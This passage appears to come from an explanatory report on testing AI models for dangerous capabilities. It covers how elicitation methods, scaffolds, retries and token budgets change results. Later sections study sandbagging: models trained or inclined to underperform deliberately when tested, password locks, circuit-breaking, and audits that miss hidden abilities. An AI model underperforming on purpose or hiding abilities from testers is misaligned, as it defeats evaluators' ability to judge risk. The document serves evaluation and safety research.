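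In the library example, suppose the tester forgets to give the model a command line and tries 5,000 spreadsheets instead of fifty. The model unlocks none of them. The rule of three puts its success rate below 0.06%, but that limit applies only to a model without a command line. An intruder who has one might get a much higher success rate, and testing more spreadsheets without a command line can't rule that out.

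More attempts do help when the earlier failures were partly bad luck, as with the spreadsheet that a model opens one time in ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows a similar effect for harmful answers. Models that looked safe when asked each question once gave at least one harmful answer to many more of the questions when asked repeatedly, with no special prompting. The paper also proposes a way to estimate such rare probabilities from far fewer samples. Kaur's claim that no benchmark of practical size can certify very rare behaviour assumes independent trials and ordinary counting, so methods of this kind could weaken it if they work well.

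An upper limit is not a best guess, although cautious people sometimes use it as one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can mislead later decisions that use the number. Suppose a developer tested last year's model on only thirty prompts, saw no harmful answers, and recorded the upper limit of 10% as its harm rate. A new model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time will look like an improvement, even though the old one may have been much safer. The paper argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", so it recommends using everything known beforehand and keeping the whole range of uncertainty.

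A large benchmark can provide strong evidence about common behaviour. If a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable model to one in 200, a clean run through 520 prompts provides 3.78 bits of evidence, more than the skilled campaign. A model with a true rate of one in 100 has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts cleanly. The same assurance for a rate of one in 10,000 requires almost 30,000 prompts. The number of prompts a developer needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as acceptable, Kaur calculates that a clean run has to cover 915 prompts for the one-in-100 rate and about 92,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

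Kaur adds that for behaviour as common as one in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This claim is about how often a model misbehaves, so it does not contradict the idea that one success settles whether the model can misbehave. A model that misbehaves on one in 100 prompts would give about five harmful answers in 520 on average, so seeing only one suggests that the rate is lower. On whether a model can produce an output at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced success is strong evidence, and that for rare events a null result is almost no evidence at any sample size.

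### The numbers a developer would have to publish

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each null result. The entries include the type of harm and the threat it represents, what the tester counted as one trial, the number of independent trials and of successes, how many answers the model gave to each prompt, and how strongly the trials overlap. The tester also reports q₁ and the positive control used to measure it, a figure or upper limit for q₀, and the resulting likelihood ratio. For the elicitation procedure, the tester needs to give only the general type, such as a fixed set of prompts or an adaptive campaign. A developer could therefore complete the template without publishing any of its prompts or scaffold, and a reader who trusted the figures could still do the calculation.

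Published reports have fallen far short of this. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge how far the trials overlapped. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows why such details matter. Four of 328 prompts drew an answer worse than a standard refusal, but the model answered each prompt five times, and the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, which is what users would need to know to judge how often they would receive one.

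Kaur's claim that developers already hold all the data the template requires is optimistic for q₁ and q₀, as the paper's own list of limitations makes fairly clear. Measuring q₁ requires a model that is known to have the ability and responds to elicitation much as the new model does. Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities have begun to provide such measurements. If the new model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, but the model used to measure q₁ did not, the measured q₁ will be too high. Measuring q₀ requires a model known to lack the ability, which may be harder to establish. An upper limit on q₀ is enough, though, because overstating q₀ only makes a null result look weaker than it is.

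Kaur's figures of 90% and 10% are invented illustrations, as are the 90% and 20% in the library example. Stone and colleagues also had to estimate detection rates, and they capped their estimate for the ships' sensors at 90% because past searches had shown that manufacturers and operators tend to overestimate them. A developer's estimate of its own detection rate probably deserves a similar cap.

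## How prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget change the result

Testers have got very different results from the same model. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. The next version, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but anyone who saw only Anthropic's figure would have badly underrated Sonnet 3.6.

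Researchers have to change one part of the set-up at a time to find out which part caused a gap like this. An ablation is an experiment in which the change is to remove a part.

### Prompts and answer formats

A prompt affects how a model interprets its task, and therefore when it stops. METR (2026) ran GPT-5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which people mostly use interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 wrote a report to a nonexistent user, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR thinks agents might do moderately better with a prompt that discouraged them from giving up early.

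The answer format can affect a model's score as much as the wording of the question. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models have to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's report on o3 used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

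When a question has one correct option, a model can answer it by recognising that option or by eliminating the others. In the harder version, it has to judge every option correctly to get the question right. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer that clears new models by comparing them with older ones could have concluded from the tie that o3 was no better at virology.

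Scoring software can also reject correct answers because of their formatting, as it did in METR's runs when some answers contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading transcripts from tasks where one scaffold had done much worse than another, then re-scored the runs. A tester with only one scaffold would have had no such discrepancy to investigate.

### Tools and scaffolds

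Tools let a model check whether its last step worked, and a scaffold determines how the model uses that information. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the scaffold matters on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attempted 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In the second, it played three roles, planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing it. In the third, it had to write a complete plan before using any tools.

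The largest gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault that mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points, so a tester who didn't notice the fault would have missed half of the effect. On the harder questions, models in the elaborate scaffolds used their tools less but recovered more often from mistakes partway through.

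Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the ReAct version browsed the web differently. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, whereas a determined user would switch it on.

Other comparisons have found larger effects. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs in a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Liu and colleagues of publicly ranked scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. With the same model, the scaffolds solved from 20% to 80% of the tasks.

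But some careful comparisons find almost no difference. METR tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back by trying the specialised coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given chance of success. When METR resampled the data to allow for chance, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

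In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences could have been chance. However, token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A tight token limit would probably have turned much of that difference into a difference in success rates.

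These results are easier to reconcile if the scaffolds in the METR and Vats and Golev comparisons were all reasonably good. Swapping one competent scaffold for another may change little, while a crude or faulty one can remove most of a model's score. A reader who knows only that a developer used "a scaffold" can't tell whether it was a competent one. The choice of scaffold may affect comparisons between models less than it affects absolute scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the models fairly stable. A mediocre scaffold therefore weakens a claim that a new model falls below a fixed danger level more than it weakens a claim that the model is no better than an old one.

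A scaffold can also supply ability the model lacks. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a small program and built a flaw-finding system around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The complete system found all nine. They then removed the parts they had made by hand, including rules that match suspicious code patterns and a collection of ready-made test inputs. Without those parts, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws in the running program.

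Riegler and colleagues had refined the system against the same nine flaws used to test it, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would do elsewhere. The ablation does show that conventional software accounted for nearly all of the system's performance. If attackers could easily add the same software, reporting only the weak result without it would be a misleading way to support a claim that the model lacks the capability. Crediting the strong result to the model would be just as misleading.

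### Repeated attempts

Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Judging by the first score, the model could do little of the work, but someone who could run it several times and keep the best result would have found it quite useful.

More attempts can help a model by letting it revise an answer within one run or start afresh and avoid an earlier mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied both at AISI. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same simple scaffold and tested them on mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, which ended early if it kept repeating itself. In half of the runs it learned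 whether each answer was right, and in the other half it saw only "Your answer has been saved".

Revising answers helped on all five benchmarks, most of all on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Scores there rose by 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and by 9 points when it wasn't. An intruder trying passwords finds out whether each one works, but an amateur choosing between laboratory procedures gets no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report whether they gave the model feedback and justify that choice.

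These figures count a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models tended to find a good answer and then make it worse.

McFadyen and colleagues divided one run's token budget among ten separate runs. The share of HealthBench questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, and the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. The same change added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where the model has to work through many steps in a software environment. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens. Ten attempts with too few tokens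 each can therefore produce a worse result than a single long attempt.

### Larger inference budgets

A model uses tokens for each command it runs and each result it reads. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Token use varied a lot around this trend, but a fixed token limit will generally cut off the longest tasks first, and these may include the most dangerous ones.

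Until late 2025, extra budget rarely made much difference on hacking tasks, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from failures. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. They gave older and newer models budgets far above the usual ones, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Average success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so most attackers could afford far more than a typical test allows.

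The budget also changes the figures that policymakers see. AISI estimates that the best models can complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Policymakers who saw only the first figure might think a full day of expert work was well beyond the models.

AISI knows this and deliberately keeps the lower limit for some of its published trends. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit makes models comparable over time, and without it success rates are too high for the institute to calculate time horizons. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

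The token budget can determine whether a test detects a capability at all. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model has finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, and the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With a limit of 10 million tokens, AISI would not have seen any model it had tested finish the attack.

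Mythos Preview failed a second simulation in the same tests, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the office-network part. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this doesn't prove that better elicitation would have worked the first time. But a report that gave only the first score could have led readers to draw a conclusion about industrial systems from a test in which the model hadn't got past the office network.

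McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. The table gives the average gain in points from each change they tested. For the token budget, the gain is measured from the top of the range testers normally use. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repair tasks.

| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Revising answers within a run | Ten runs sharing one run's budget |
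|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 (from 64,000 to 5 million) | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 (from 1 million to 10 million) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 (from 7.3 million to 10 million) | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 (from 16 million to 30 million) | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 (from 16,000 to 10 million) | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems, and the gain from a larger budget varied a lot between models. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the budget grew by only about a third. Extra tokens seem to help most when the model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, which it can't do for a medical question.

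### Reading a curve of score against effort

A tester can avoid choosing one budget by plotting the score at every budget up to the largest one tried. In the curves that McFadyen and colleagues draw, each point gives the share of runs that had reached a correct answer by the time they had used that many tokens. The last part of the curve is the most useful to someone judging an inability claim. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget B, its slope is

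slope at the end = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope of less than one point as a sign that the curve has more or less levelled off.

Suppose a model opens 34% of the librarian's spreadsheets with 5 million tokens each and 40% with 10 million. Its score rises by about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (6/log₁₀ 2). If the trend continues, the model will reach 50% at about 32 million tokens and 60% at 100 million. The 40% score is only a lower bound, so a developer that considers 50% dangerous can't use it to claim that the model falls short, because the model might reach 50% with about three times the budget. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's set of hacking tasks and found that all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

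A rising curve doesn't prove that a larger budget would help, though. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR ran the test again with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. METR had told the model how many tokens it had left, and worried that a model running short might rush to submit many answers at the end, making the curve jump, so only the longer run could show whether 8 million tokens had been enough.

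A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it can mislead when the score is all or nothing. In "The Last Ones", no model completes the attack within 30 million tokens, so a curve of completed attacks would stay at zero up to that point even for models that later finish. AISI therefore also counts how many of the 32 steps each model completes. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A tester can use the step count, unlike a zero, to find where the model stalled and try to fix the problem.

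Even a curve that levels off well above zero describes only one way of using a computing budget. On HealthBench, nearly 10 million extra tokens added almost nothing, but ten separate runs did far better than one long run with the same total budget. Curves over tokens also don't show how the model would perform with a different scaffold or after fine-tuning. And a limit on steps or time can flatten a curve while the model is still making progress.

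Whether more tokens would have helped depends partly on why the failed runs ended. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks stopped because the model kept repeating the same answer, so more tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped much. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs used up their tokens.

AISI and Irregular also suggest plotting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high for small budgets because few attempts succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as unsuccessful runs continue. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what a cost-conscious attacker would spend. It doesn't mark the limit of the model's ability, since a government determined to get into a particular network may pay more.

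AISI's most recent results include a failure of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, with safeguards off and no defenders responding, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra results show that a model could break into the network with AISI's set-up, but they don't show that Sol had enough help, because a stronger model may succeed with a set-up that is too poor for a weaker one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

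### Whether better models need less help

Hidden methods would gradually become less of a problem if elicitation mattered less with each new model, and there is some evidence that it does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best available scaffolds with a basic one on a benchmark of software repairs. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but later results showed signs that the gap was narrowing. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, models were running out of hard questions on that benchmark, or scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the latest models.

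McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from fresh starts than older models did on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from revising their answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they got more questions right the first time.

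Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support it. GPT-5.5 fit the prediction, with gaps of only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, however, the strongest gained the most from an elaborate scaffold on the harder questions. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its sensitivity to scaffolds than how strong the model was.

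AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. One recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's trend for the past year is also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so the choice of budget affects how fast the field seems to be moving. A token limit that was generous for last year's model may therefore cause testers to miss much of what this year's model can do.

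Some of the apparent convergence probably comes from tasks that models now mostly solve, where better elicitation can raise scores only slightly. Claims that a model lacks a capability are about tasks it still fails, so this kind of convergence does little to support those claims.

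## Testing elicitation on models whose hidden abilities are known

Nobody knows what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done at its best, so nobody can say how much AISI's methods missed. Researchers avoid this problem by testing elicitation on models whose abilities they know. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and see which methods restore the ability without the password.

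In the library example, a researcher could take a model that opens eight of the ten held-back spreadsheets and train it to open only one unless the prompt contains the word "marmalade". If a tester who doesn't know the word gets the model to open seven, the tester's method has recovered six of the seven hidden successes. If the model still opens only one, the method has failed to elicit an ability that the researcher can show is there by adding "marmalade" to the prompt.

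### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the technique in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to copy a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. The locked models were DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. Without the password, a locked model therefore makes the mistakes a weaker model would make, rather than refusing or writing nonsense.

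The main experiments covered 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what is wrong with code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam on many academic subjects. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. The code explanations improved quickly but never matched the model's level with the password.

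The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their own results with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Those demonstrations may have been too poor to bring out everything Claude 3 could do. The researchers could make this criticism only because Anthropic had disclosed where the demonstrations came from.

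Sometimes nobody can write a good demonstration, but a tester can still recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this case with reinforcement learning, which lets the model try many times and trains it on the attempts that succeed. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution for the training to reward. It recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when a model's visible score is close to zero, which is also when a developer is most likely to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

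### The Elicitation Game

A model may also underperform because it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Later studies mostly use password-locked models as a stand-in for sandbagging models. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used them to compare fine-tuning with two less resource-intensive methods, prompting and activation steering. In activation steering, testers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it answers. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and code generation.

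Hofstätter and colleagues also built a more resistant kind of model by adding "circuit-breaking" to the password lock. Circuit-breaking is further training that scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Prompting recovered the multiple-choice ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

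They released their models, so others could try again. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several methods on four of them, all built from Mistral models. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly after elicitation. The instruct versions had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the base versions. Guessing among four options would score about 25%.

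| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
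| Adjusting selected parts of the network | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last method, which the paper introduces, retrains only the attention heads (small units that move information between words) whose links to related heads weaken most when a model underperforms.

The two prompting methods did equally well on the locked base model but differed by 34 points on the circuit-broken one. A developer that had tried only the weaker method could have written "we tried prompting" and reported a score close to guessing, even though adding five words at the start of the answer might have more than doubled that score.

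Fine-tuning did worse than five examples in a prompt on both password-locked models, which doesn't fit well with the earlier results. The training examples may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues took them from a pool of 400 MMLU questions, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that recovering multiple-choice abilities takes hundreds of demonstrations, and that demonstrations from outside the locked subjects help little. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning of the locked base model, so a tester who trained that model only once could easily have got an unusually low score.

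### A second attempt at steering

Steering failed in 2025, but a different version of it worked a year later. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, first found the direction v in a model's internal activity that best separates its locked state from its unlocked one. Ordinary steering pushes the activity h some distance along v. Le and colleagues instead set its position along v to t\*, the value it has when the model is unlocked:

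h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then jumped. Resetting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so it usually leaves the model locked. Setting it to +68 recovered 98% of the hidden performance. Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also worked well on the two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked with a password.

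An evaluator would struggle to use this method on an unfamiliar model, though. It needs a few examples of the model's internal activity when the model is performing at its full ability, and Le and colleagues got theirs by using the password. When they used no password, recovery fell to about 28%.

The new steering method failed against circuit-breaking, and the tests also showed how scoring can mislead. On the released circuit-broken model, steering appeared to recover at least 89% of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues scored only which answer the model chose. When they let it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%. On a circuit-broken model they built themselves, even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. So although fine-tuning is the best general method in these studies, its failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

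### Why a report should name the method

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides elicitation into prompting a model that doesn't refuse, with or without a scaffold, and fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task, and treats the two as needing separate arguments. Prompting is more convenient because developers can use the same non-refusing model to test many abilities. The experiments on locked models show how much weaker a failure is as evidence that a model lacks an ability when developers have only prompted it.

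In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison as a contest at AISI. One team trained five models, two with a hidden ability, and another team investigated them without knowing which two. The investigators tried putting worked examples in the prompt, along with sixteen other prompts, including instructions to underperform and Bible verses. Cedar, a password-locked model, improved less than two models without a hidden ability. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct solution by a stronger model then raised its score above the level it reached with its password.

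If a developer reports only that it tried many prompts and the model failed, a reader learns that those prompts don't bring the ability out, but little about what someone with the weights could do. If the developer fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the same kind of task and the score barely moved, the reader can be fairly confident that the model had no such skill ready to use. She would still want to know who wrote the solutions, how many there were, how closely they matched the test, and how many times the developer repeated the training.

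"Fine-tuning" can also mean training that only stops a model from refusing. In the AISI contest, this training recovered none of the hidden performance and made the models worse at most tasks, although some earlier studies had used it successfully. A report that mentions fine-tuning without saying what it was for could therefore be describing either the best method in the contest or one of the least useful.

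### OpenAI's attempt to find a ceiling

In August 2025, OpenAI published an unusually open account of fine-tuning as elicitation, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025). The company was about to release the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models, which anyone could then download and retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

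The researchers first used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal question sets, as well as laboratory protocols with mistakes inserted by another model. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It also scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher.

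The model's hacking improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. They tried imitating successful solutions and several ways of choosing the best of many attempts, and no method added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. On a set of simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

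The biology result is better evidence of a ceiling than the flat hacking scores. The biology training clearly worked, since scores rose substantially, yet the model still fell short of the experts even though the training aimed directly at that gap. The hacking scores are harder to interpret. The model mismanaged its time, misunderstood how long its tools could run, and abandoned promising approaches. A better scaffold might partly fix these problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used only basic scaffolds and that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies. No model in the comparison could get through the simulated networks unaided, so that test also lacked a positive control.

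Readers can make these criticisms because OpenAI disclosed so much of the method. Wallace and colleagues specify the attacker, the budget, most of the training data, the tools and the techniques that failed. They also list reasons their result may be too low, including small training sets and their decision not to train the model on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. They published only an outline of the training procedure and kept the retrained weights private to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can see what the experiment covered but can't repeat it exactly.

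### Locked models as positive controls

A developer could use locked models to test its own elicitation team. It would take the model it plans to evaluate, choose a skill close to the dangerous one, and lock that skill behind a password in some copies. It would then mix these with copies that have nothing hidden and give them all to the team without the password. The share of locked copies from which the team recovers the skill is an estimate of the team's detection rate.

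The team should work under the same conditions as in a real evaluation, including the deadline. The AISI investigators had 80 working hours for the stage of the contest in which they could train the models, and they ran out of time before they could set up training for tasks that use tools. The second locked model, Oak, had only one hidden ability, in a set of hacking challenges that required tools, so they missed it and recorded a null result. After the contest, the researchers fine-tuned Oak on a single solved challenge and its score rose by 35 points, which suggests that the team could have found the ability with more time.

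A useful estimate of a method's detection rate requires more than a few locked models. AISI's practice round and final contest included a total of four, and fine-tuning on one example recovered the hidden abilities of every locked model the researchers tried it on. Even if they tried it on all four, a method that works on only 47% of such models would succeed on all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If a team recovered the skill from 18 of 20 locked models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from about 68% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues therefore decline to give a detection rate.

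### Artificial locks and natural gaps

A detection rate measured on password-locked models may overstate the rate for real ones. A password lock can be a simple rule that switches between two ways of answering, and training can remove a simple rule quickly. A natural gap between what a model can do and what it shows may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do the hidden task especially well when the password was present, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than it would normally be.

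To see how much the locking method mattered, they trained very small models on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the whole task before acquiring the lock, and others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still few. This suggests that adding the lock at the end makes elicitation look somewhat easier than it is.

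Le and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared models that underperformed because of a prompt instruction with models that underperformed because of a password lock. The internal directions that separated good performance from bad in the two groups were almost at right angles, and a direction learned from the first group recovered practically none of the hidden performance in the second. At least for this method, a positive control is informative only if its ability is hidden in the same way as the real model's, and nobody knows how the real model's ability is hidden.

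An artificial lock can also be harder to undo than an ordinary failure to elicit an ability. Researchers designed circuit-breaking to resist elicitation, while a model that fails because of a vague prompt may need only a clearer one. A method that fails on a circuit-broken model could therefore still work well on most of the failures testers meet. Testers also can't use locked models to judge whether a scaffold is good enough, because the password reveals only what the model can do with the tools it already has. To check a scaffold for long hacking tasks, they need a stronger model that is known to succeed.

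### Teaching instead of revealing

Fine-tuning on the hacking challenges raised Oak's score by 35 points, while its password raised it by 13, so most of the improvement from fine-tuning didn't come from the hidden ability. Models with nothing hidden also improved, some by 10 points. At noughts and crosses, most of the models rose to nearly 100% after seeing one game. The computer opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstration.

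This error is on the safe side for an inability claim, because failure after training that could have taught the model the task is stronger evidence of a limit than failure without such training. But fine-tuning can also damage a model, as the training against refusals did in the AISI contest, and a damaged model will fail for reasons unrelated to its original ability. Testers can check for damage by confirming that the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks haven't fallen, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss after removing its refusals.

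Researchers have begun to limit how much a model can learn in order to measure the difference between revealing an ability and teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can store very little new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of the ability. *Bits That Count* measures how much information a model absorbs in training and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level.

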